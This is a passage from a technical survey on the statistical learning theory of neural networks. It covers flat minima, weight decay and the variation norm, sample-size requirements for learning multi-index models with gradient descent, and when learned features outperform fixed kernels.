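A more favourable result holds under a much stronger condition than a curvature below 2/η. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) consider two-layer networks that fit every label exactly and whose Hessian trace, the sum of curvatures over all directions, is nearly the lowest possible among such networks. The target is a sum of a few functions that each depend on one unknown direction, a simple kind of multi-index model. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples equals the number of inputs, and the neurons have no biases.

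Under these conditions, the flattest interpolators generalise. Their excess error is at most about n^(−1/2), or a slower power of n if the noise or the approximation error is too large for that rate. Vardhan and colleagues also examine interpolators whose input weights are nearly perpendicular to the true directions, which predict badly. With ReLU neurons, the trace for these networks is at least about √n times the minimum. An old objection to the idea of flat minima is that rescaling the weights can make any good network sharp, but no rescaling can close this gap.

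The reason is similar to why small weights help. For ReLU neurons without biases, Vardhan and colleagues show that the lowest trace reachable by rescaling is about √d times the sum of |v|·‖w‖ over the neurons. That sum is the ordinary variation norm. The factor p², which let neurons at the edge add almost nothing to the trace, disappears because every neuron fires on about half of the Gaussian inputs.

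The theorem needs almost noise-free labels. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 neurons, and ignoring constants, the standard deviation of the noise must be below about 0.0007 for a target of ordinary size, and below about 0.00002 to get the rate n^(−1/2). With more noise, the labels have a large component that no useful feature can explain, and every interpolator becomes as sharp as a bad one. The theorem also has d growing with n, so it doesn't give the slope of a learning curve at fixed d. In its own regime, it is still far more informative than the bound for all flat networks, whose rate, n^(−1/(2d+2)), is 0.997 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples.

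Vardhan and colleagues state that their results carry over to networks with biases, but a direct calculation casts doubt on this for ReLU neurons. If the target is φ(u·x), with u a unit vector and no noise, a single neuron can compute it exactly, with a trace of about √d after the best rescaling. Biases also make it easy to give each example its own neuron, because Gaussian inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular to one another. After rescaling, each of these neurons adds about 2|y|·√d/n to the trace. The average of |y| is 0.4, so the total is about 0.8·√d. By this measure, the second network is slightly flatter than the exact one, even though it outputs zero on almost every fresh input.

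In the accompanying experiments, Vardhan and colleagues used 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 neurons without biases. They fixed input weights with a chosen alignment to the true directions and then solved for the flattest output weights. For sums of five one-direction functions, the flattest solutions had low test error with every activation tested. For a function of a single direction, test error was low with leaky ReLU and quadratic activations but not with ReLU. It was also not low for a target that depended on 50 directions at once.

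A convex solver, not gradient descent, produced these networks. Choosing a step size limits the largest curvature but does not minimise the trace, and Vardhan and colleagues know of no algorithm that provably reaches the flattest interpolators in their setting.

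## Do small weights avoid the dimension penalty?

Small weights avoid most of the dimension penalty, but only for certain targets. In a two-layer ReLU network, weight decay limits the variation norm of the fitted function. If the target also has a bounded variation norm, the network with the lowest penalised training error learns it with a rate exponent above 1/2 for any input dimension d. But as d grows, fewer functions of any given smoothness have a small variation norm.

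### From weight decay to the variation norm

A neuron computes v·φ(w·x − b). If we multiply w and b by a positive number and divide v by the same number, the output doesn't change, but the weight decay penalty does. For a neuron with |v| = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2, half the sum of squares is (64 + 4)/2 = 34. Rescaling it to |v| = ‖w‖ = 4 lowers this to 16, the smallest possible value, because

(v² + ‖w‖²)/2 ≥ |v|·‖w‖

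with equality only when the two sizes match. At a global minimum of the penalised training error, every neuron must already be balanced in this way, or rescaling would reduce the penalty further. Weight decay therefore selects the same functions as a penalty on the sum of |v|·‖w‖ over the neurons. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this equivalence. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, use a version in which the network also contains a linear function that the penalty ignores.

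The variation norm of a function is the smallest such sum over all ways of building the function from neurons, including continuous mixtures of infinitely many neurons. It is infinite if every such sum is infinite.

Width has no direct effect on this norm. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half the output weight, leaves the norm unchanged. Parhi and Nowak also show that, among networks of every width, some minimiser of the penalised error has at most n − (d + 1) neurons, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. With 512 examples and ten inputs, the limit is 501 neurons. A network of 2,048 neurons and one of two million therefore have the same lowest penalised error.

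### Barron's sampling argument

A bounded norm helps in high dimension because a small random sample of neurons can approximate the whole network. Suppose f is a sum of neurons with input weights of length 1 and output weights c₁, c₂, …, whose absolute values add to M. Also suppose the inputs lie in the unit ball and each neuron's boundary is within distance 1 of the centre.

1. Pick one neuron at random, with probability |cₖ|/M, and multiply its output by M and by the sign of cₖ. At every input x, the expected result is f(x).
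2. Average m independent picks. The expected value is still f(x). No neuron's output exceeds 2 on the ball, so the variance is at most 4M²/m.
3. Average over the inputs as well. The expected squared error is at most 4M²/m, and at least one draw must do as well as the average. Some network with m neurons therefore has a squared error of at most 4M²/m.

The bound does not depend on the input dimension. With M = 1, a squared error of 0.01 takes at most 400 neurons, whether there are two inputs or two thousand. Parhi and Nowak trace the underlying lemma to Maurey and Pisier. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) proved that sigmoid networks with m neurons achieve a squared error of order 1/m on targets whose Fourier transform has a finite first moment.

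To get from approximation to learning, Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the cost of estimating about md weights from noisy labels:

excess error ≈ C²/m + m·d·log n/n

where C is the Fourier moment. The two terms are equal when m = C·√(n/(d·log n)), which gives an error of order C·√(d·log n/n). With C = 1, ten inputs and a million examples, m is about 85, so the network has only about a thousand weights. Barron's guarantee relies on keeping the network small, and so does not cover overparameterised ones.

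### Limiting the norm instead of the width

Bach limits the variation norm rather than the number of neurons. Suppose there are N candidate neurons with output weights cₖ. The variation norm is Σ|cₖ|, while the corresponding kernel norm is √(N Σcₖ²). If the function uses all the candidates equally, with cₖ = 1/N, both norms are 1. If it is a single neuron with an output weight of 1, the variation norm is still 1, but the kernel norm is √N, which grows without bound as N increases.

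If a function depends on only a few directions of its input, its variation norm is no larger than it would be if the function were defined on those directions alone. The adaptive rates in Bach's theorems come from this property.

Parhi and Nowak found the exact exponent for targets with a bounded variation norm. Barron's random draws waste some neurons by placing them close together. Spreading them more evenly over directions and offsets reduces the squared error to order m^(−1−3/d), which is the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

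excess error ≈ m^(−1−3/d) + m/n

The terms are equal at m = n^(d/(2d+3)), where the error is n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). Parhi and Nowak prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate over this class. They also prove that linear methods, whose predictions are fixed weighted sums of the labels, cannot guarantee a rate faster than n^(−3/(d+3)). Kernel regression with a fixed penalty is a linear method.

| Inputs d | Exponent with a norm penalty | Data needed to halve the error | Highest exponent for linear methods | Data needed to halve the error |
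|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times | 0.75 | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 0.62 | 3.1 times | 0.38 | 6.3 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 3.4 times | 0.23 | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 3.9 times | 0.03 | 22 billion times |

The slope still flattens as inputs are added, but it never falls below 1/2, so halving the error takes at most four times as much data. The limit for linear methods equals Stone's exponent for s = 3/2, so in the worst case a linear method does no better on this class than on arbitrary functions of that smoothness.

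Parhi and Nowak illustrate the difference with a triangular wave that has two inputs but varies along only one direction. The network recovered it well, while a thin-plate spline, which is a kernel method, did not. They tuned both methods by hand and compared the pictures by eye, so the comparison doesn't test the rates.

Yang and Zhou extend the guarantee to finite networks of any width above about n^(d/(2d+3)), for any distribution of inputs in the unit ball. With ten inputs and a million examples, the minimum width is about 400 neurons, ignoring constants, and the network becomes overparameterised at about 83,000. The bound is the same at both widths because their proof relies on how closely functions of norm at most M can match random noise at the training inputs, which depends on M and n but not on the number of neurons. Under a suitable norm penalty, overparameterisation therefore does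 no harm, but it doesn't make the error fall faster as n grows.

The penalty strength λ has to shrink as the sample size n grows, at about the same rate as the error. Yang and Zhou set λ to order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3))·log n, whereas the weight decay that helped in the controlled experiments was probably constant.

### What a small norm excludes

The exponent does not reflect the size of the norm. In Parhi and Nowak's bound, the error for a target with norm C is proportional to C^(2d/(2d+3)), which is nearly proportional to C when d is large. With ten inputs, if the norm doubles, it takes about 2.9 times as much data to reach the same error.

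Some functions have a modest norm in every dimension. If f(x) = g(u·x) for a unit vector u and a smooth g, the norm is the integral of |g″|, not counting any linear part. For g(t) = sin(πt) on the unit ball, the norm is 4π, or about 12.6, regardless of the number of inputs.

The norm is much more restrictive for functions that vary in every direction. Parhi and Nowak describe how to compute it with the Radon transform. We slice the input space with parallel hyperplanes, integrate f over each slice, and differentiate the result d + 1 times with respect to the slice's position. Up to a constant, the norm is the total absolute size of that derivative over all positions and directions.

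The cone f(x) = max(0, 1/2 − ‖x‖) has a slope of at most 1. With one input it is a triangle with norm 4, but with three inputs its norm is infinite. The norm then depends on the fourth derivative of the integral of f over a slice at distance t from the centre. This integral is proportional to (1/2 − t)² just before the slice leaves the cone at t = 1/2, and zero after that. Its second derivative therefore jumps at t = 1/2, its third contains an infinitely narrow spike, and its fourth has no finite total size. Each ReLU neuron bends along a flat boundary, and no mixture of neurons with a finite norm reproduces a sharp bend along a sphere.

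Yang and Zhou (2023) show more generally in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* that sufficiently smooth functions have a finite variation norm. For ReLU networks, more than (d + 3)/2 derivatives are enough, which is 6.5 with ten inputs and 51.5 with a hundred. A network can still approximate a rougher target, but it may need a very large norm. Coming within 0.1 of every Lipschitz function with constant 1 requires a norm of order 10^((d+1)/2), which is about 300,000 with ten inputs and 10^50 with a hundred.

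For targets below this smoothness threshold, Yang and Zhou prove that a norm-penalised network achieves Stone's exponent, 2s/(2s + d), if λ is well chosen. With ten inputs and s = 2, that is 0.29 instead of 0.57. The same training objective is therefore optimal for both kinds of target, but it still incurs the full dimension penalty on ordinary smooth functions.

### Reaching the minimum

Like the least-squares theorems for deep networks, these guarantees are for a global minimum, in this case of the training error plus the penalty. For ten inputs and a million examples, getting within about 0.0004 of that minimum would be enough, ignoring constants, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to get that close.

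Allowing infinitely many neurons makes the problem convex in the output weights, but leaves infinitely many weights to fit. A greedy algorithm can avoid handling them all by adding one neuron at a time, but at each step it must find the neuron whose output best matches the remaining errors. Bach points out that this search is NP-hard for ReLU neurons, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve it in every case. Bach also tried easier convex versions of the search that run in polynomial time, but the number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with d. These versions therefore bring back the dimension penalty that the variation norm avoids.

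### When the smallest norm misses the structure

Even an exact minimiser may fail to find simple structure in the data. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford show this with the parity function in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*. Each input is 1 or −1, and the label is the product of all d inputs. The label depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a zigzag function along a single direction fits all 2^d possible examples.

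With 100 inputs, this zigzag has a norm of about 2,000. A function that uses many directions can have a smaller norm. Consider one narrow bump at the midpoint of a direction whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, up to scale. The bump gives the right label to the 8% of examples that are perpendicular to that direction and zero to the rest, and its norm is 40. Averaging such bumps over all 2^100 directions, and dividing by 0.08 to restore the height, fits every example with a norm of about 500. In general, the best function of one direction has a norm of order d^(3/2), while the minimum is of order d. The norm minimiser therefore varies in many directions, even though one would be enough to fit the examples.

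This preference also increases the amount of data needed. About d random examples are enough to identify a parity function in principle, because each label gives a linear equation modulo 2. Yet if the number of examples, n, is well below d²/√(log d), Ardeshir and colleagues prove that, with probability at least one half, every minimum-norm interpolant predicts hardly better than always answering zero. Memorising n labels takes a norm of at most 4n·√(log d)/d, whereas parity needs at least d/8. When d and n are both 1,000, these bounds are about 11 and 125, so memorising needs a much smaller norm.

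The result shows that minimising the norm does not always uncover low-dimensional structure, but it doesn't contradict the (d+3)/(2d+3) rate. That rate describes how fast the error falls as n grows with d and the norm held fixed, whereas parity's norm grows with d. About d³ examples are enough for the minimum-norm interpolant to learn parity, so the number needed grows at most polynomially in d, not exponentially.

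Parity is an extreme target because it changes sign whenever any one input does. Ardeshir and colleagues also consider cosine waves of period ρ along one direction. Up to logarithmic factors, approximating such a wave requires a norm of order √d/ρ² using a single direction and at most √d/ρ using many. The advantage of using many directions therefore disappears as the period approaches 1, and slowly varying targets may not have this problem.

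### Cheaper neurons near the edge

The ordinary variation norm gives the same weight to a neuron that is active on half the ball and one that is active only on a tiny cap at its edge. The second neuron contributes far less to the average squared error, which suggests giving it a smaller weight. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) develops norms that do this. For a neuron whose boundary is a distance t from the centre, the weight is (1 − t)^((d+2)/4). With ten inputs and t = 0.9, this is 10^(−3), still far above the corresponding weight of 10^(−12) in the norm bound that flat minima satisfy.

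This discount doesn't make the functions harder for a network to represent. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, confirm that m neurons still achieve a squared error of order m^(−1−3/d). The error bound they prove for learning from examples, however, depends on h, the largest distance from any point in the ball to its nearest training input. With noise-free labels, the minimum-norm interpolant has a squared error of at most order h^(3/2). Since h shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), this upper bound falls no faster than n^(−3/(2d)), which is n^(−0.15) with ten input variables.

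Their bound is tight when every training input is at least a fixed fraction of h away from the boundary. A cap of depth proportional to h then contains no training inputs, and a neuron active only on that cap, with a weighted norm of 1, has a squared size of order h^(3/2). The labels don't depend on the neuron's sign, as with the empty cells in the noise-free minimax bound, so no method can do better in the worst case.

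Inputs drawn uniformly from the ball do come closer to the boundary, but some cap with a volume of about 1/n will still be empty. The same reasoning then limits the exponent to 3/(d+1), or 0.27 when d = 10. The ordinary norm penalises a neuron active only on such a small cap too heavily for it to matter. Whether the dimension penalty returns therefore depends largely on how heavily the norm penalises neurons near the boundary, which is also why Liang and colleagues could separate small-weight solutions from flat ones.

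### Deeper networks

Weight decay favours a few large components over many small ones more strongly in deeper networks. For a chain of L weights whose product is c, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L·|c|^(2/L), which is proportional to |c| for two layers but to √|c| for four. With two layers, one chain with c = 1 has the same minimum penalty as four chains with c = 1/4 combined. With four layers, the minimum penalty is 4 for the single chain and 8 for the four chains combined.

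Kaiqi Zhang and Yu-Xiang Wang used this effect in 2023 to prove rates for deep networks with weight decay. Yang and Zhou report that these rates approach the optimal rate as depth goes to infinity, but that the theory gives no way to choose the penalty. The optimal rate still depends on d because it is for classes defined by smoothness. Parhi and Nowak write that perhaps the most important open question is what rates deep networks achieve in a function space specific to such networks.

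A smallest-weight solution may not exist. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) studies losses that measure how well a network fits the target's values and slopes over a whole region, instead of at a finite set of examples. With one hidden layer of fixed width, a best network exists, and as weight decay shrinks to zero, the penalised solutions approach a best network with the smallest possible weights. For a network with two hidden layers, of four and six neurons, the paper constructs a target that the network can approximate as closely as we like but never match, and the weights grow without limit as the fit improves.

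## Can training find the few directions that matter?

For a wide range of targets, gradient descent can find the few directions that matter, often with a number of examples roughly proportional to the input dimension d. It cannot do this in the kernel limit of wide networks, where the first-layer weights barely move. Outside that limit, the weights can turn towards the directions the target depends on. This is called feature learning. Most of the theory concerns multi-index models with Gaussian inputs.

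### The first gradient

The simplest case is a single-index model, y = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. Suppose that the d inputs are independent standard normal variables. Take one neuron, v·φ(w·x), with ‖w‖ = 1 and v so small that the output starts near zero. The first gradient step on the squared error then adds to w a multiple of

v·(average of y·φ′(w·x)·x)

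How strongly this pulls w towards u depends on m = u·w, the alignment between the two vectors.

1. Write g as c₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, where h₁(t) = t, h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2, h₃(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6 and so on are the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. Let b₀, b₁, b₂, … be the coefficients of φ in the same expansion.
2. The average of h_k(u·x)·h_k(w·x) is m^k, and polynomials of different degrees average to zero. The average of y·φ(w·x) is therefore c₀b₀ + c₁b₁m + c₂b₂m² + …
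3. The pull towards u is v times the derivative of this sum with respect to m, which is c₁b₁ + 2c₂b₂m + 3c₃b₃m² + …
4. A random w is nearly perpendicular to u, with m of about 1/√d in size.

If c₁ and b₁ are not zero, the pull's initial strength does not depend on d. For g(t) = t², c₁ is zero and the pull is proportional to m. It vanishes when w is perpendicular to u, because −u would give the same labels as u. For g(t) = t³ − 3t, the pull is proportional to m², so with 10,000 inputs it starts at about a ten-thousandth of the strength it would have for a linear target.

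### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) derive a sample size from this observation in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. They expand the expected loss in powers of m around m = 0 and call the degree of the first non-constant term the information exponent, k. For the squared loss, k is the lowest positive degree at which both g and φ have a non-zero Hermite coefficient.

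Their algorithm is online gradient descent, which uses each example once. It moves w by δ/d times the gradient and then rescales w to length 1. A rough calculation shows how k determines the number of examples:

1. One step increases m by about δ·m^(k−1)/d.
2. The gradient from a single example has a length of about √d and consists mostly of noise. Rescaling w after the step therefore reduces m by about δ²·m/(2d).
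3. The increase is larger than the reduction only if δ is below about m^(k−2), which is d^(−(k−2)/2) at the start.
4. With the largest such δ, doubling m takes about d^(k−1) steps, and each step uses up one example.

| Information exponent k | Example of g(t) | Examples needed, in order of size | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t³, or a single ReLU | d | 100 |
| 2 | t² | d·log d | 460 |
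| 3 | t³ − 3t | d² | 10,000 |
| 4 | t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | d³ | 1 million |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove these thresholds are correct up to logarithmic factors. They assume the expected loss depends on w only through m and keeps falling as m rises from 0 to 1. The theorem covers only one weight vector, so for neural networks it describes a single neuron whose activation already matches g.

For k of 2 or more, training uses nearly all of its examples to reach a first noticeable alignment between w and u. It then needs only about d more to bring w close to u, which is roughly 1% of the total when k = 3 and there are 100 inputs. In *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) find that batches of up to about d^(k/2) examples shorten training but don't change the total number of examples needed.

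### Getting more out of each label

The d² requirement for the cubic comes from the training method. The cubic g(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6 exceeds 0.82 only when t is above 2, and is below −0.82 only when t is below −2. A statistician could therefore keep the 4.6% of examples with labels beyond ±0.82, flip the sign of the inputs whose labels are negative, and average the resulting inputs. This average has a component of about 2.4 along u, plus noise of length √(d/N), where N is the number of examples kept. The noise is as large as the component along u when the total number of examples, n, is about 4d, or 400 examples when d = 100.

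Online training with squared error misses this signal because its first gradient weights each input by its label. For this cubic, the contributions from extreme and moderate labels then cancel exactly. Weighting by almost any nonlinear function of the label prevents the cancellation. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, does this by clipping large labels in its gradient. With a clipping threshold of 1, it lowers the cubic's information exponent from 3 to 1.

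Using the same examples more than once has a similar effect. After a step on the example (xᵢ, yᵢ), the weights contain a multiple of yᵢ·xᵢ. When training uses the example again, w·xᵢ therefore depends on yᵢ, and so does φ′(w·xᵢ). The second update multiplies xᵢ by a nonlinear function of yᵢ, even under squared error.

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels. It is 1 for the cubic above and at most 2 for every polynomial. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two results that use it in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. In 2024 Jason Lee and three co-authors proved that about d examples are enough for networks that reuse data to learn single-index targets with a generative exponent of at most 2. In 2025 Alex Damian, Lee and Joan Bruna showed that a broad class of efficient algorithms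 needs about d^(k/2) examples when the generative exponent k is 2 or more, and that a spectral method succeeds with about that many.

### One cubic, three sample sizes

A rotation-invariant kernel needs about as many examples as there are cubic patterns, roughly d³/6, even though this target depends on only one direction.

| Method | Examples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
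|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d³/6 | 170,000 | 170 million |
| Online gradient descent, squared error | d² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Methods that transform the labels | d | 100 | 1,000 |

The advantage over kernels depends on the target. For g(t) = t, a kernel also needs only about d examples.

### Several directions at once

Zhang and colleagues extend the d-example result to multi-index targets, g(Ux), where U picks out a fixed number of directions and g is a polynomial. They train a two-layer network one layer at a time, using separate data for each layer. While the output is still close to zero, a first-layer step with suitable weight decay multiplies each neuron's weights, up to scale, by the matrix

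M = average of q(yᵢ)·xᵢxᵢᵀ

where q(y) is the slope of the loss at a prediction of zero. With unlimited data and q averaging zero, M would stretch the hidden directions and send all others to zero. With n examples it also contains noise of size √(d/n).

Suppose M stretches the strongest hidden direction by 1 and the weakest by 1/κ. A random neuron starts with a component of about 1/√d along each of them. After T steps, the weakest component is about κ^(−T)/√d and the noise is about (d/n)^(T/2), so the signal is visible when

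n ≥ κ²·d^(1+1/T)

One step needs about d² examples, as in the earlier guarantee for networks. More steps bring the power of d closer to 1, but too many turn every neuron towards the strongest direction. Avoiding this over T steps takes about d·log d·T²·κ^(2T) examples. With 10,000 inputs and κ = 2, the two requirements total about 400 million examples for one step, 10 million for two and 54 million for three. The best T grows like √(log d), and the number of examples needed is then d times a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of d.

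The theorem assumes noise-free labels and a smooth activation that is flat at zero. The loss must also make M respond to every hidden direction. The cubic above fails this condition under squared or Huber loss, because the average that defines M is zero for an odd target.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of loss matters for learning the target h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂), where h₄ is the fourth Hermite polynomial. This target has information exponent 4 but generative exponent 2. They trained a network of four neurons with a cosine activation on d = 200, 300 or 500 inputs and measured the best cosine similarity between any neuron and either true direction, taking the median of ten runs. Under squared error, the median stayed near zero even with 80 examples per input. Under Huber loss, it jumped from near zero to near one at about 20 examples per input for all three values of d. With 500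 inputs, that is 10,000 examples, whereas d³ is 125 million.

The constant threshold in n/d is good evidence that the required sample size grows linearly with d, though only over a narrow range of d. A run counts as a success when one neuron finds one of the two directions, so success does not show that the network learned the target. Training with squared error failed, so if those runs passed over the data many times, as is usual, reusing the data did not help by itself at these sample sizes.

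In another experiment, the target was (x₁² + ½x₂²)/√(5/2) and the four neurons had a quadratic activation. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest power α such that n = d^α examples brought the test error below a threshold. The power fell towards 1 as d grew, as it would if the required number of examples were C·d for some constant C. However, the search began at α = 1.1, and a threshold of 1.0 is uninformative because always predicting the target's mean gives a squared error of 1.

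### What sets the slope afterwards

Once training has found the directions, only a low-dimensional problem remains. Suppose the target depends on r directions and g has smoothness s. Estimating the directions from noisy labels leaves an error of about r·d/n, and estimating g adds the usual rate in r dimensions, so roughly

excess error ≈ r·d/n + n^(−2s/(2s+r))

The learning curve is flat until the sample size n reaches about d, the number of inputs, and then falls at a rate that does not depend on d. With one relevant direction (r = 1), smoothness s = 2 and 100 inputs, the d/n term dominates the error until n reaches 10^10, so the error falls at close to n^(-1) at any practical sample size. A method that assumed only smoothness would have a guaranteed rate of n^(-0.04).

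The error bound in Zhang and colleagues' theorem also has an exponent that does not depend on d, and it falls like n^(−1/2) in a wide enough network. But for a polynomial of degree four with 100 inputs, a logarithmic factor in the bound is close to a million, so the bound does not predict the error in practice.

Many targets have a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, study sums of one-direction functions in which the k-th has a weight proportional to k^(−γ), with γ above 1/2. Direction k becomes detectable at about k^(2γ)·d examples. At sample size n, the method has therefore found about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) directions, and the squared weights of the rest add up to

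excess error ≈ (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ))

For γ = 1, the exponent is 1/2 for any number of inputs. Each newly found direction lowers the error slightly, and many of these small drops together look like a power law. Once all the directions have been found, the exponent becomes 1. In simulations with 2,000 inputs, ten directions and γ = 1, this change came at about 100 examples per input, as predicted.

No method can recover the directions at a faster rate. Defilippis and colleagues prove that a two-layer network achieves this rate if a spectral method sets the first layer and ridge regression fits the second. The spectral step resembles the start of gradient descent, but the full procedure is not ordinary training. Functions like h₄, which have no quadratic component, are harder for efficient algorithms. With γ = 1, the exponent for these functions drops from 1/2 to 1/4, so recovering the tenth direction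 takes about 10,000 examples per input instead of 100.

Evidence from networks trained more conventionally supports this. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) reports that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent have measured exponents that match the best possible values. It also finds that a network of the best size has a lower error but a flatter slope than a wider one, because it never fits directions that cannot yet be learned from the data.

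Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, examined the abrupt start of learning in networks of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained the networks to fit the product of a few input coordinates, using gradient descent with added noise and weight decay. The networks learned almost nothing below a critical sample size. Above it, neurons slightly better aligned with the relevant coordinates received larger updates. As these neurons improved, they left less error for the other neurons to fit, and weight decay then kept those other neurons small. A theory without this feedback predicted when learning began but greatly underestimated how fast the error then fell. Including the feedback removed a penalty proportional to d and reproduced the measured curves.

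### How weight decay shifts the exponent

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* derives how the error depends on the sample size n and input dimension d for two-layer networks with a quadratic activation, noisy labels and a target whose kth component shrinks like k^(−γ). With the best weight decay at each n, the error falls like (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)) and eventually like d²/n. The best weight decay per example shrinks like n^(−1/2).

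With too little decay, the error first falls at the optimal rate, then rises to a peak at about n = d², where the network has just enough freedom to fit the noise, and then falls again.

If the decay is too strong and stays fixed, the exponent doubles to 2 − 1/γ, but the error is higher. With γ = 1, 100 inputs and a penalty of λ = 10, the exponent is 1 instead of 1/2. At 100,000 examples, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.1, compared with 0.03 under the best decay. The error falls faster because the excessive penalty has less effect as the number of examples grows.

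These formulas rest on equations proved for n proportional to d². Extending them to other sample sizes is a conjecture, but the formulas agreed closely with simulations of 100 to 800 inputs. They describe the global minimum of the penalised loss. *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (2026) cites work by Bordelon and colleagues showing that feature learning can improve the training-time exponent for targets outside the initial kernel's space.

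### Local and layered targets

Images and text have structure that a few linear directions do not capture. An image's label may depend on many small patches of nearby pixels. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, shows that very wide convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from one patch, can overcome the curse on such targets by adapting to their spatial scale. If the patch size replaces d in the noise-free formula 4/d, patches of nine pixels give an exponent of 0.44, whereas a full image of 784 pixels gives 0.005. This analysis uses the infinite-width limit, where the kernel is fixed, so the gain comes from the connections the designer chose, much as additive splines gain from the built-in assumption that the target is a sum.

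Hierarchical data are closer to the compositional targets for which least-squares networks have fast rates. In a model that Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced, a class label expands into s symbols, and each symbol expands into s more, for L levels in total. This produces an input of d = s^L symbols. Each label or symbol has m interchangeable expansions. With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 5, an input has 32 symbols, and each class has 4³¹, or about 5 × 10^18, different inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks can learn the task from only about m^L examples per class, or 1,024 here. For fixed s and m, this number grows as a power of d.

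The network can do this because interchangeable groups of symbols have the same correlation with the label. With enough examples to measure those correlations, a layer can give all members of a group the same representation, leaving a problem with one fewer level for the next layer. Favero proves a similar polynomial requirement for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, when they learn such grammars.

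Depth can also help a network ignore irrelevant inputs. *Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model* (Li and Lin, 2025) starts from a kernel with fixed patterns and lets gradient descent change each pattern's weight along with its coefficient. If the target depends on only d₀ of the d inputs, the exponent rises from 2s/(2s+d) to 2s/(2s+d₀), and the stopping time does not depend on d₀ or s. With ten inputs, two of them relevant, and s = 2, the exponent rises from 0.29 to 0.67. In this example, the theorem requires the initial kernel's space to have a smoothness above 7.5. Extra layers of weights relax this condition, and one layer is enough to lower the threshold to 5, which the kernel needs in any case. Because the patterns stay fixed, the model can learn which coordinates matter but cannot adapt to an arbitrary direction.

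### When fixed features do better

Learned features can also make predictions worse. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, compare two ways of fitting noise-free labels on the unit sphere with a very wide two-layer ReLU network without biases. In the feature regime, the network is the interpolator with the smallest variation norm, which uses at most n distinct neurons. In the lazy regime, it is the interpolator of the fixed tangent kernel. The target is a random function that varies equally in all directions, and its smoothness is ν. The exponents are

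lazy: min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1)

feature: min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1)

Both predictions are sums of about n similar pieces, either single neurons or kernel functions centred on the training points. The training points determine the target's variation only down to the spacing between them, n^(−1/(d−1)). At finer scales, the prediction keeps the shape of its pieces. A ReLU neuron has a sharp kink, while the kernel is smoother when there are more than two inputs because it averages over a continuum of neurons. If the target is very smooth, the kinks that remain in the prediction are the main source of error.

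| Inputs d | Lazy exponent, very smooth target | Feature exponent, very smooth target | Smoothness above which lazy is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.33 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 1.03 | 51 |

Petrini and colleagues derive the exponents by a scaling argument instead of a full proof. Experiments on a constant target with two, three and five inputs agreed with these exponents, except in one case where training had not run long enough.

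The objection is sound, but it matters least when the curse of dimensionality is most severe, because fixed features have the steeper slope only when both slopes exceed 1. For a target with ten inputs and ν = 2, both slopes are 0.44, so neither fixed nor learned features avoid the curse. The random target also has no special directions to find, which removes the main reason for learning features.

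On three standard image data sets, fully connected networks predicted better in the lazy regime than when they learned features. Petrini and colleagues suggest that this is because small deformations of an image rarely change its class, and a sparse set of neurons is poorly suited to representing a function that barely changes under them. They deformed test images by moving each pixel by about one position on average, and compared the change in the prediction with the change caused by random noise of the same size. The lazy networks were consistently less sensitive to the deformations. This fits the explanation but does not establish that sensitivity caused the difference in error.

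Learned features therefore work better when the target varies along only a few directions. Fixed features work better when the target varies smoothly in all directions, or hardly changes under transformations that a few neurons cannot represent. The architecture also matters, because training makes the predictions of modern convolutional networks less sensitive to deformations. Petrini and colleagues say the reason is not yet understood.

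## Do learning curves on real tasks follow the dimension of the data?

Learning curves on real tasks only loosely follow the intrinsic dimension of the data. When researchers know this dimension in advance, it usually gives a valid lower limit on how steeply the error falls. But the measured slope is often about twice that limit, and it also depends on the target function and the network.

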